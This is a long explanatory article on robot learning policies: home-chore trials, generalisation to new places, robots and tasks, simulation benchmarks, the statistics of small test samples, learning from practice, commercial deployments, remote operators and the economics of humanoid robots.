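| Fold towels | four folded towels are in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Make the bed | two pillows and both duvet corners are at the head, and the duvet is flat | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
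| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

A long chore gives the robot many chances to fail. If each toy is an independent trial, the robot must succeed with about 94% of individual toys ($0.4^{1/14} \approx 0.94$) to put away all 14 in 40% of attempts. The same calculation gives about 89% for the four towels. The robot may therefore have been better per item with toys, its worst chore, than with towels. Both per-item figures are lower if failures cluster in a few difficult homes.

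The gap between 237 and 35 successes is far too large to be luck, and it shows that pre-training on human recordings is much better than no pre-training. But the control was weak, because it started from random numbers, while most current policies start from a vision-language model. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, did too, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. To find out whether human recordings are a better starting point than a vision-language model, Figure would have to run a third policy that started from one.

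### Do 183 failures mean that the robot cannot generalise?

Competitors concentrated on the failures. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) includes two of their replies. Tony Zhao, who helped develop ACT and now runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, wrote that useful work requires reliability as well as generalisation. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, argued that a system generalises only if it works in a new place every time, and that the results therefore prove that imitation learning does not generalise.

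Ensslen's definition combines how often a robot fails in a place it knows with how much more often it fails in a new one, though a test can separate the two. A robot that finished 57% of chores in the home where it trained and 56% in other homes would generalise very well but still fail at over 40% of its chores. The 56% result alone doesn't show which kind of failure dominates. To find out, Figure would have to test the same policy in a home where it had trained.

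The closest evidence is a comparison with Helix 02, which had to train on data from the place where it would work. According to 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much chore data, in homes it had never entered. If the comparison is fair, these chores are hard for Figure's robots even in familiar places, and many of the 183 failures would have happened in familiar homes too. The evidence is indirect, because the two models differ in more than where they trained.

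Zhao's objection is harder to answer. Sunday's own system, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%). 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's result, because each of Sunday's trials was one garment and each of Figure's was four towels that also had to end up in the basket. But a robot that folds 99.1% of items successfully would fold four in a row 96% of the time, compared with Figure's 62%, so the different way of counting explains only a small part of the gap. Different robots, fabrics and rooms might explain the rest.

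Figure argues that more data will raise the score. It trained networks on one, two, four and eight portions of Index and measured how far their predicted movements were from the correct ones. The error fell with each doubling, and the first three results predicted the fourth to within 0.54% of the curve's whole range. Such a smooth curve helps a company decide whether to pay for more data. But it measures the error in predicted movements, not how many beds the robot made, and the comparison in real homes covered only two conditions, with Index and without it. Xiaomi's experiment with handheld grippers is better evidence that data improves performance in new places, because it counted completed jobs at several dataset sizes.

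The range of homes was also narrow. All 30 were rentals in one region, and the 极客公园 reporter thought they still looked like well-lit show homes in the video. A flat full of someone's belongings would be a harder test.

### A familiar task on an unfamiliar robot

Physical Intelligence tested a different kind of novelty with π0.7 by moving a familiar task to another robot. Most of the model's laundry data came from a small, light, two-armed robot. Ai and colleagues had it fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and were mounted at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The company had recorded other jobs on the UR5e pair, but no laundry.

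Each attempt began with a shirt lying flat on the table. The robot had to make three folds, each within five inches of the intended line, and the finished shirt had to get the top score for neatness. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts, with the help of generated images of the next goal. People steering the small robot usually tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. Instead of copying that movement, π0.7 brought the UR5e grippers down vertically, which suits those arms better.

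For comparison, ten of the company's best teleoperators tried the same job without practice. They averaged 375 hours of experience, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. Their expertise makes this a demanding standard, but it is easier to match because the clumsy arms were new to them and they would probably have improved within an hour.

Smaller differences between robots cause less trouble. π0.7's two predecessors could also set a table on a robot with no data for that job, because several other robots had supplied examples. The older π0.5 did badly when all the data for a job came from the large arms and the test used the small ones. In the most extreme of the simpler tests, the recorded examples showed two-armed robots putting shirts into a paper bag, with one arm holding it open. π0.7 did the job with a single UR5e arm, which was tall enough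 to lower the shirts in from above.

This result could lower costs. Heavy industrial arms are awkward to teleoperate, but if skills carry over, a company can record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use the learned skills on the machines a factory already owns.

### When is a task new?

π0.7 also attempted jobs for which Physical Intelligence had collected no data. Some were short, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, or wiping a pair of headphones. Ai and colleagues put success on unfamiliar tasks, or on unfamiliar pairings of task and robot, at 60% to 80%, and often above 90% on tasks from the training data. Failures were thus at least twice as common on new tasks.

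Variety in the training data seems to explain what did carry over. The team trained one version of the model without the 20% of robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse than the full model on short new tasks, while the second did about as well.

The model could not complete longer jobs without help. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and got partway. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and a second network trained on those conversations could later give the instructions about as well as the person.

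Whether the air fryer was really new is disputed. Physical Intelligence searched its data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some from DROID, a public collection recorded with another type of arm. The company described all of these as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company's video of the DROID example shows an arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. The same actions with a sweet potato in place of the bottle would make up most of the test task.

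Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they cannot determine which tasks are truly unseen. They add that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is new or a new combination of old parts, because either way nobody has to record more demonstrations. That argument is fair for a customer who wants a potato cooked, but less satisfactory for predicting what the robot will do with an appliance that resembles nothing in its data. A direct test would be to delete every recording that involves an air fryer, retrain the model and measure how far the score drops, but retraining a model of this size for every question is expensive.

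Verifying that a place is new to a robot is much easier than verifying that a task is new. Figure can be sure that its robots have never entered a particular house, but a task such as "put an object in a drawer-like container" may already be in the training data under many different labels.

### From 5% to 95% by rewording

BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes a researcher named Shi, who said the robot succeeded 5% of the time in an early version of the π0.7 air fryer experiment. The team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task to the model, and the success rate rose to 95%. Shi blamed the team's prompt writing for the early failures.

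The network's adjustable values did not change in that half hour. The robot could already pull the drawer and drop in the potato, but the first wording failed to bring out those movements. Rewording the instruction for half an hour takes far less work than collecting hundreds of demonstrations and training on them. But a customer who words a request badly may get a success rate of only 5%.

This episode shows a difficulty in measuring what these models can do. Without the rewritten instructions, testers would have reported in good faith that π0.7 cannot use an air fryer. Other models' low scores may also be due to poorly written instructions, particularly when testers spend less time on the instructions for a competitor's model than on those for their own.

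Rewriting a prompt until its score improves can also inflate the result. If a team tries ten wordings, each with a true success rate of 50%, and gives each one ten attempts, there is about a 43% chance that at least one wording succeeds eight or more times. A team that reports only the best wording would then claim a success rate of 80% or more for a robot that works half the time. This kind of luck can easily make a mediocre prompt look good, though it cannot turn 5% into 95%. The team can avoid the problem by choosing the wording first and then measuring it on fresh attempts.

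### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can move a camera or dim a lamp, keep everything else the same, and repeat the test thousands of times. The most widely used simulated test is LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks for one robot arm, released in 2023. A policy usually trains on 50 demonstrations of each task and then attempts it in the same scene, with the objects in slightly different starting positions. The best policies now score close to 100%.

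LIBERO-Plus, a 2025 extension, varies seven things: the layout of the objects, the camera's position, the arm's starting posture, the lighting, the background, the wording of the instruction and the noise in the images. It found that modest changes cut the scores of leading policies from 95% to below 30%. Scores fell especially sharply when the camera's position or the arm's starting posture changed. Rewording the instruction had little effect because the policies largely ignored the instructions. In a familiar scene, the picture was enough to identify the task.

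Many policies fail when the camera moves because they receive an image and output a position measured from the robot's base. To connect the two, the network has to learn where the camera is, and if every demonstration used the same camera position, it memorises that position. If the camera is then moved 5 cm to the left, a mug appears further right in the image, and the policy reaches for a place where there is no mug.

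*CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by expressing every movement relative to the camera. When the camera moves, the picture of the mug and the correct command change together, and ordinary geometry converts the command into joint movements. The team had to work out where the cameras had stood in a large amount of other people's data, which they did by matching a computer model of each robot to its outline in the video. Mixing in movements measured from the robot's base made the model worse. The model, from Microsoft and several Chinese universities, has only 2.4 billion adjustable values and scores 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Robots can therefore learn to cope with these particular changes, though developers now know them in advance.

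RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for simulated two-armed robots, set in clean scenes and in randomised ones with clutter and changes in lighting, textures, table height and the wording of instructions. Policies trained only on clean scenes often do much worse in randomised ones. In the benchmark's 2025 results, π0's success rate fell from 46% to 16%, and ACT's from 30% to 2%. Liang and colleagues report that their model succeeds 74.0% of the time in randomised scenes after training on clean ones, and 95.3% of the time when its training also includes randomised scenes. Even this stronger model fails more than five times as often when the variation is new to it.

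These numbers measure the effect of novelty better than Figure's 56% does, because the tasks, robot and scoring stay the same throughout the comparison. They are weaker evidence about real homes. About 70% of the hours of robot data behind CogACT2 came from simulators, so a simulated kitchen is closer to its training data than a real one would be. A simulator also varies only what its programmers thought of, so it leaves out details such as a wobbling table.

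Benchmarks also become too easy, and their replacements begin with very low scores. On RoboDojo, no model in Xiaomi's comparison completed even 14% of attempts. Judged by that benchmark alone, the problem would look hopeless, even though LIBERO scores suggest it is solved.

### What eight successes in ten attempts mean

Testing real robots is slow, so many published results are based on 10 to 50 attempts per task. If a robot puts a mug on the rack in 8 out of 10 attempts, its success rate over thousands of attempts could be well above or below 80%.

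If the true rate is $p$, the share of successes in $n$ attempts varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. About 95% of the time, it lands within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$. The values of $p$ that are compatible with the result are therefore those for which 0.8 lies within that distance. Their limits solve

$$|0.8 - p| = 1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{10}},$$

which gives $p = 0.49$ and $p = 0.94$. This range is a *95% confidence interval*. The robot may fail half the time or once in seventeen attempts, and ten attempts cannot tell which. With 80 successes in 100, the interval narrows to 71%–87%.

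Comparing two robots takes even more attempts. If one succeeds 8 times in 10 and another 5 times in 10, the difference may be due to chance. Two equally good robots with 13 successes between them would differ by at least this much about 35% of the time. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 70% and 80%, a team needs about 290 attempts with each robot. At five minutes per attempt, including putting everything back, that is 48 hours of work for a single task.

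The human results in the shirt-folding test illustrate the problem. Ten operators made three attempts each, and the interval for 24 successes in 30 runs from 63% to 90%. The robot's 80% is consistent with parity, but it would also be consistent with operators who are clearly better or worse. (The published 80.6% cannot be right for 30 attempts, because 24 successes make 80.0% and 25 make 83.3%, so either the count or the percentage is slightly off.)

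Figure's 420 attempts give a much narrower interval, 52% to 61%, if they are independent. They probably aren't, because each home hosted 14 attempts on average, and a low bed or a slippery table would affect several of them. If all attempts in a home ended the same way, 420 attempts would contain no more information than 30, and the interval would widen to 39%–72%. Figure reports at least one success in every home, which rules out this extreme, so the correct width is somewhere between the two. For claims about new places, 30 homes with 14 attempts each are much better than one home with 420.

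### Why laboratories' numbers don't match

Success rates are hard to compare because test conditions differ, as well as because samples are small. π0.5 completed 83% of cleaning steps in its makers' own test but succeeded in only 6.9% of attempts on RoboDojo, and both figures may be correct. A success rate depends on the model's extra training, the robot, the tasks, the starting positions, the time limit, the wording of the instructions and the scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the result, so "π0.5 has a success rate of 83%" is incomplete without them.

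The choice of tasks probably matters most. Laboratories test jobs that their robots can sometimes do, because if every version scored zero, the results would not show which was better. The scoring method matters next most. Most of the longer π0.7 tests use points. Loading the air fryer earns one point each for opening the drawer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the drawer. A robot that opens the drawer and lifts the potato but then drops it on the floor scores 50%, whereas Figure would have counted the attempt as a failure.

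Bias from resetting the scene is harder to see. Before each attempt, a person puts the mug back, and a few centimetres or a slightly better angle can decide whether the attempt succeeds. Someone who knows which policy will run next and hopes it wins may unintentionally place the mug more helpfully. Lighting changes during the day and grippers wear, so the comparison can also be unfair if one policy runs in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

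In the comparisons run by Robbyant and Xiaomi, each company's own model performed best. This could happen without dishonesty, because engineers know how to train, prompt and set up their own system. The air fryer example shows how much that knowledge can affect results.

The Toyota Research Institute's 2025 study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, tested policies in about 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. The policies took turns in random order, and operators did not know which one was running. The main result was that policies pre-trained on many tasks needed a third to a fifth as much data to learn a new task as policies without pre-training. Their advantage was largest when conditions differed from those in training. The study was rigorous but not independent, because the institute was testing its own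 models.

RoboArena, which several universities started in 2025, comes closer to independent evaluation. Its laboratories use the same type of arm and camera set-up. An evaluator arranges any scene, types any instruction, watches two unnamed policies attempt the task in turn from the same starting position, and records which did better. Both policies face the same scene, wording and judge, so those choices no longer favour one policy. Developers cannot train for the tasks in advance because evaluators invent them.

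The results become a ranking in roughly the way that chess results do. Each policy gets a strength, $a$ for one and $b$ for the other, and the model assumes that evaluators prefer the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+e^{b}}.$$

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded preferences. If $a$ exceeds $b$ by 1, for example, evaluators should prefer the first policy in 73% of the contests that don't end in a tie. This lets RoboArena compare two policies that were never tested against each other, as long as both were tested against some of the same policies.

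A policy can rank first and still not be good enough to use. If one robot drops the mug and the other never finds it, the first may win the comparison even though neither finished the task. RoboArena also tests only one kind of arm at a table, so we can't use it to judge how a humanoid performs when it has to walk around an unfamiliar bedroom.

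## Reliability in daily work

A packing robot that handles 95% of its items correctly would beat nearly every laboratory result for robots in unfamiliar places, but a warehouse might still reject it. If it packs 165 items an hour, it fails about eight times an hour, or roughly once every seven minutes. Each failure needs an *intervention*, in which a person steps in, on site or remotely, to keep the robot working.

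A robot that handles $r$ items an hour and succeeds with a share $p$ of them needs $r(1-p)$ interventions an hour, so small differences in $p$ near 100% matter a great deal.

| Success rate per item | Interventions per hour at 165 items | Average time between interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.25 | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 1.65 | 36 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.165 | 6 hours |
| 99.99% | 0.0165 | 61 hours |

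Moravec's customers wanted about six months between mistakes, which is more reliability than any row of the table shows. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, in which this robot would pack 165,000 items. To meet the customers' standard, it could get only one of them wrong, a success rate of 99.9994%.

Jobs with many steps are even harder, because the success rates of independent steps multiply. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a ten-step job about 60% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it about 90% of the time. To finish 99% of ten-step jobs, the robot must get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

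This arithmetic assumes that a failed step ruins the job. If the robot detects every failed step and retries it once with the same odds, each step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75% ($1-0.05^2$), and the ten-step job succeeds 97.5% of the time. Detecting failures can therefore improve reliability as much as preventing them. But a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, and retrying can't undo some failures, such as a spilled cup of coffee.

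High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. A robot that never fails in $n$ attempts could still have a true failure rate as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that its robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a company needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, far more than laboratories usually make.

### How a robot learns from its own practice

Demonstrations rarely get a robot to such rates. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) says that training on demonstrations easily produces a robot that succeeds half the time, but very rarely one that succeeds every time. In November 2025 the company tried adding practice. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, started from a vision-language-action model that had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and gave it further demonstrations of one job. They then repeated a loop:

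1. The robot attempts the job hundreds of times. During some attempts a teleoperator watches and takes over when something goes wrong.
2. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, the *value function*, trains on all the attempts to estimate how far the robot is from finishing.
4. Software uses these estimates to label each movement as good or bad.
5. The policy trains again on everything, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. At work, the robot always receives the label "good".

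The value function is used because a failure often shows up long after the mistake that caused it. For example, if the robot picks up an espresso machine's *portafilter*, the metal basket with a handle that holds the ground coffee, at the wrong angle, it will struggle to lock the basket into the machine half a minute later. Labelling only the movements just before the failure would mark the insertion as the mistake, when the error was in the grasp.

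The reward is simple. Every time step costs one point, finishing successfully costs nothing more, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. The value $V$ of a situation on the way to success is then minus the number of steps left. To score a movement, the software looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second, and calculates the *advantage*:

$$A = -50 + V(\text{after}) - V(\text{before}).$$

Suppose the robot is 1,000 steps from a finished espresso, so $V=-1000$. If the estimate is −930 a second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 930 + 1000 = +20, because the robot did 70 steps' worth of work in 50. If instead it grips the portafilter badly and the estimate falls to −1,400, the advantage is −450. The grip itself is penalized because the value function has trained on attempts in which such a grip led to trouble.

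Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own movements counted as good. For folding T-shirts, which the robot already did reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to 10%. They labelled every human correction as good. π0.7 later used quality scores in a similar way, but people assigned them.

| Job | Time limit | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 2 rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | over 90% success after one round, 50% more items an hour after two |
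| Fold a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | 450 attempts alone, 287 with corrections | more than twice as many an hour, under 90% success |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 1 round: 414 attempts alone, 429 with corrections | more than twice as many an hour, over 90% success |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | 2 rounds of 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | output fell after the first round and doubled in the second, with about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

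Failures fell by about half on the shirt and espresso tasks. The robot could also learn to avoid a particular mistake. When a shirt was laid out so that the old policy often folded it with the collar face down, the robot reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts.

The team also ran the robots for long stretches. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded 50 items of laundry in a home that was new to it, and a third assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. (Physical Intelligence's web page gives the coffee run as 5:30 am to 11:30 pm, which is 18 hours.) A robot with a 90% success rate can run for hours without stopping because a failure need not end the run. Most of the box failures were attempts that ran out of time, which in a continuous run only makes the robot finish late, and a robot can keep going after a failed drink.

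The conference version of *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) tested each robot in the place where it had practised, so these gains are in reliability at a known job. In the T-shirt task, a policy that learned from demonstrations and corrections but not from the robot's own attempts did worse than the full method. Each round took an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100 chip, and people still had to judge the attempts, take over and reset the scene.

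Going from 95% to 99.9% success means cutting failures fifty-fold, or nearly six halvings in a row. Nobody has shown that the halving continues for that long, and there is reason to expect it to slow because robots have fewer failures to learn from as they improve. In 960 attempts, a robot fails about 96 times at 90% success but only about once at 99.9%. Only a large fleet at work would collect rare failures quickly, which supports Goldberg's proposal to put robots into service first.

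Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators do not always correct well and that taking over disrupts the robot's work. Correcting well is harder on humanoids, where a person has to steer a whole body and two many-jointed hands at once. *ROVE* (2026) finds that such corrections are often hesitant or wrong, and trains a value function to pick out the useful parts. *BEE* (2026) observes that people correct a robot consistently in some directions of movement and erratically in others. It trains a network to predict both the correction and its consistency, and keeps the policy close to the human only where people are consistent. With equal practice, *BEE* averaged 91.2% success over three real tasks and one simulated one, against 57.5% and 42.1% for two earlier methods, and it needed the fewest interventions on the real tasks.

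Other work limits practice to the few seconds of a task that need it. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of a screwdriver, which is easy to pick up compared with lining it up with a tiny screw. A small extra network learns the harder step as the robot practises, in a few hours or even minutes.

### Paid work

Companies use the word "deployment" both for pilots and for paid routine work. A pilot tests whether a robot can do a job, and the customer loses little if it stops. In routine work the customer depends on the output every day. Nearly all the figures below come from the companies that make or use the robots, and no outside body has audited those figures.

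Two start-ups described their robots' paid work in a February 2026 post by their model supplier, Physical Intelligence (2026). One of them, Weave, has robots that fold clothes for businesses in the San Francisco Bay Area, including a laundromat, while remote specialists step in to correct folds. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's general training, interventions per load fell by 50%, and cases in which the robot missed a grasp at least twice in a row fell by 42%.

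Ultra's robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses across the US, and the company calls them "revenue-generating". One worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. In Ultra's comparison, π0.6 packed successfully more often than π0.5. Adding Ultra's own recordings to the general training increased the number of items packed per hour.

By October, Physical Intelligence was offering its models to other developers over the internet. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists partners in farming, cooking, manufacturing and warehousing. Actor, in Utah, has a wheel loader that scoops material into a dump truck on a commercial job. In four days of trial and retraining, Almond, in San Francisco, taught a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges off spacers used in the same model of robot. These examples show how quickly a small team can now start a robot on a new job, but a video of a loader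 at work is much weaker evidence of how often it needs help.

Some robots with narrower jobs have longer records. Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins, has worked under a commercial contract since June 2024 at a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO. In November 2025, Agility said Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins there. That is a small volume, about 280 bins per working day over 17 months, which a person moving one bin a minute would finish in under five hours.

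Amazon, which develops robots for its own warehouses, reported in May 2025 that one had stowed more than 500,000 items on fabric shelves at roughly human speed. It said that its Vulcan robots, which stow and pick using touch sensors, could handle about three quarters of the types of item it stocks. People handle the rest. A robot that can skip the items it is likely to drop will have a much better record than one that must handle every item. Dex-Net's 99% also benefited from this kind of selection.

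### Pilots in factories

Figure has published more detail than most companies about its robots at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment in which Figure 02 humanoids placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. They worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Those hours amount to about 125 shifts, or six months of weekdays, so the rest of the 11 months presumably went to testing and setup.

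The robots had 84 seconds to load three parts, each to within 5 mm. Loading 90,000 parts takes 30,000 such cycles, or 700 hours at the required pace. Waiting for the production line, slow cycles or stoppages could account for the other 550 hours. Figure's targets were to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no interventions. It did not publish how close the robots came to either target.

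Those two targets also measure different things. A robot that only just met the accuracy target would make loading errors in about four of the roughly 430 cycles that fit in a ten-hour shift. To meet the no-intervention target as well, it would have to fix those errors itself, or someone would have to fix them without pausing it.

Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* puts the robot's work at ten months and quotes the plant's head of logistics calling it a pilot. Assembly Magazine (2025) also describes a pilot, with two robots. The successor, Figure 03, now sorts parts onto trolleys in another hall, which is harder because the parts arrive unsorted. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this work a "first demonstration". A BMW spokesperson told Automotive Logistics, in *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*, that the aim for now is to validate the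 job and gain experience, and gave no target for the number of robots. Each robot works for four or five hours, then another takes over while it charges.

Robots in Chinese garment factories are at a similar stage. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes production trials at three clothing manufacturers, where robots from the company Aitu load fabric into sewing machines and lay cut pieces flat. Aitu says they separate two pieces of fabric correctly 97% of the time, for a single type of garment and fabric. At that rate, a robot making one separation every 20 seconds would fail about once every 11 minutes. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots do single steps well but still cannot run a whole production flow without people, and that picking up fabric is "like picking up tofu".

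The same article gives the best short record of any robot here. PIABOT Robotics says its G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error during an eight-hour trial at an electronics manufacturer, or one every 12.6 seconds. By the $3/n$ rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.13%, which at that speed means a mistake every three hours or so. A company is also more likely to publicise its best shift than an average one.

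### Remote operators and the word "autonomous"

Remote operators rescue robots that get stuck, and the recordings of these rescues become training data for the next version of the policy. Ultra says its remote team steps in when the model fails so that the order goes out correctly, and that the new data improves the next model. The customer therefore receives better work than the policy could do alone. This is a sensible way to run a business, but it makes customer satisfaction weak evidence of how well the policy works.

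The meaning of Ultra's 96.4% depends on how it is defined. If it is a share of time, as in Weave's chart, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of items, then at 165 items an hour the robot needed help with about 48 over the same shift. Even the 17 minutes could be one long intervention or a hundred short ones, a difference that would matter to a warehouse manager. The other claims are similarly unclear.

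| Claim | What the company counted | Help or failures the figure could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weave's autonomy | share of total time | many short corrections |
| Figure 02's interventions at BMW | times a person paused or reset the robot | a misplaced part that someone fixed by hand |
| Actor's wheel loader | no operator inside the machine | an operator watching or steering from outside |
| π\*0.6's 13 hours of espresso | hours without stopping | failed drinks, people refilling supplies |
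| G2's 2,283 tasks | errors in completed tasks | a person stepping in before an error happened |

The main reason to use remote operators is that one can look after several robots, though the cost of that supervision decides whether it pays. If each robot needs help 3.6% of the time, one person could in theory keep 27 robots going, but the practical number is lower because robots get stuck at random moments. With ten robots per operator, when one calls for help, there is about a 28% chance that at least one of the other nine is already stuck ($1-0.964^9$). The robot that just called then has to wait, and its output drops even though its policy is no worse.

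Remote help also needs a good connection, and so does a policy that runs in a distant data centre. Most of Physical Intelligence's October partners ran their robots this way, and some had network trouble. These policies plan only about a second ahead, so a longer dropout leaves the robot with no planned actions to carry out, and may also cut off the operator who could help.

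## Costs, hardware and safety rules

A warehouse manager who finds a robot that can do a job still has to decide whether it is worth the money. Robots and people work at different speeds, so the fair comparison is the cost of a *worker-equivalent hour*, meaning as much robot work as one person does in an hour. Let $P$ be the robot's price, $H$ the hours it works before its owner scraps it, and $m$ the upkeep per hour. Let $w$ be a supervisor's hourly cost, $n$ the number of robots each supervisor looks after, and $s$ the robot's speed as a share of a person's. The cost is then

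$$c = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{P}{H} + m + \frac{w}{n}\right).$$

The following figures are illustrative. A $60,000 robot that works 12,000 hours, about six years of single shifts, costs $5 an hour. Upkeep adds $2, and one supervisor at $30 an hour for every five robots adds $6, for a total of $13 an hour. At 60% of a person's speed, the robot takes 100 minutes to do what a person does in an hour, so that work costs about $22. With one supervisor for every twenty robots, it costs about $14.

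| Illustrative case | Robot | Upkeep | Supervision | Speed | Cost of a worker-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor per five robots | $5.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 60% | $22 |
| One supervisor per twenty robots | $5.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 | 60% | $14 |
| One per twenty, at human speed | $5.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 | 100% | $8.50 |
| No supervisor, at human speed | $5.00 | $2.00 | none | 100% | $7 |
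| One per five, robot costs $20,000 | $1.67 | $2.00 | $6.00 | 60% | $16 |
| One per twenty, robot lasts 4,000 hours | $15.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 | 60% | $31 |

Better learning can produce a policy that needs help less often, so one person can look after more robots, or one that works faster, so the owner gets more work for the same money. But even a perfect policy leaves a cost of $7 in this example, because training does not change the robot's price, lifetime or repair bills. Wear can also cancel the savings from learning. A robot that lasts only 4,000 hours costs $31, more than the longer-lived robot that needs four times as much supervision.

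### What one humanoid costs to use

Agility Robotics had to publish prices for the newest version of Digit, its two-legged warehouse robot, because it is about to list on the stock market. Crowe (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* that a customer can rent a Digit for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee. Buying one costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes each robot lasts five years. The table spreads all of these payments over the hours worked in those five years, ignoring interest.

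| Use of the robot | Rented | Rented, at 60% of human speed | Bought | Bought, at 60% of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shift, five days a week | $51 | $86 | $38 | $64 |
| Two shifts, five days a week | $26 | $43 | $19 | $32 |
| 20 hours a day, every day | $15 | $24 | $11 | $18 |

In *Agility Robotics*, a venture investor's reading of the same filing, Sankar (2026) estimates that a US warehouse worker costs $24 to $28 an hour, including benefits or an agency's fee. A rented Digit costs the same per hour if it works about 330 hours a month, or two shifts. This assumes that Digit works as fast as a person and that the customer pays nobody to watch it. At 60% of a person's speed, Digit would have to work about 550 hours a month, or 18 hours every day. Agility is aiming for more than 20 hours a day, according to Ticong (2026), in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With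 Rapid Charging*. Whether a site has that much work depends on the customer's business, and the rent stays the same in slow months.

The parts for one of Agility's Digit robots cost about $150,000. Agility's target is $75,000 once it builds 1,000 robots a year, and $30,000 at 10,000 a year. Between those two targets, the cost has to fall by about 24% each time yearly output doubles. Moravec described this spiral of growing sales and falling prices in 2000. It is hard to start because the price falls only if many customers buy, and many customers will buy only after the price falls. Agility's largest order, from one customer for 1,000 robots on three-year rentals, depends on Agility meeting certain milestones. The customer also receives rights to buy Agility shares as the robots start work. This amounts to a discount, so Agility is partly paying to start the spiral.

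### Cheap humanoids

Chinese humanoids cost far less. In June 2026 Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 yuan (about $4,300), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026) reports a claim by ENGINEAI, a Shenzhen company, that a humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than 100,000 yuan (about $14,500). The cheapest model, Noetix's Bumi, sells for 9,998 yuan (about $1,450).

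Yangcheng Evening News's *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (2026) explains how Unitree makes money at low prices. The company builds its own motors, gearboxes, joint sensors and hands, and bought-in parts make up only 14% to 18% of its costs. Its cost to make one humanoid fell from 73,200 yuan in 2023 to 62,200 yuan (about $9,000) more recently, while its gross margin rose from 44% to 60%.

Digit's parts cost about sixteen times as much, but Digit can lift 50 pounds (23 kg), while Bumi is 94 cm tall and weighs only 12 kg. If a $4,300 robot could do the illustrative warehouse job for 12,000 hours, its hardware would cost 36 cents an hour and the supervisor would be by far the largest expense. No maker has published evidence that a robot at this price can do that.

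Components for handling objects are getting cheaper too. The Chinese maker Fourier has cut the price of a sensor that measures force and twist in all directions to below 5,000 yuan (about $730). These readings help a robot insert plugs and do other jobs where its camera can't see the contact. Many jobs don't need a five-fingered hand. Digit's newest version accepts a paddle, a pincher, a claw or a five-fingered hand, so a customer who only moves bins doesn't have to maintain fingers.

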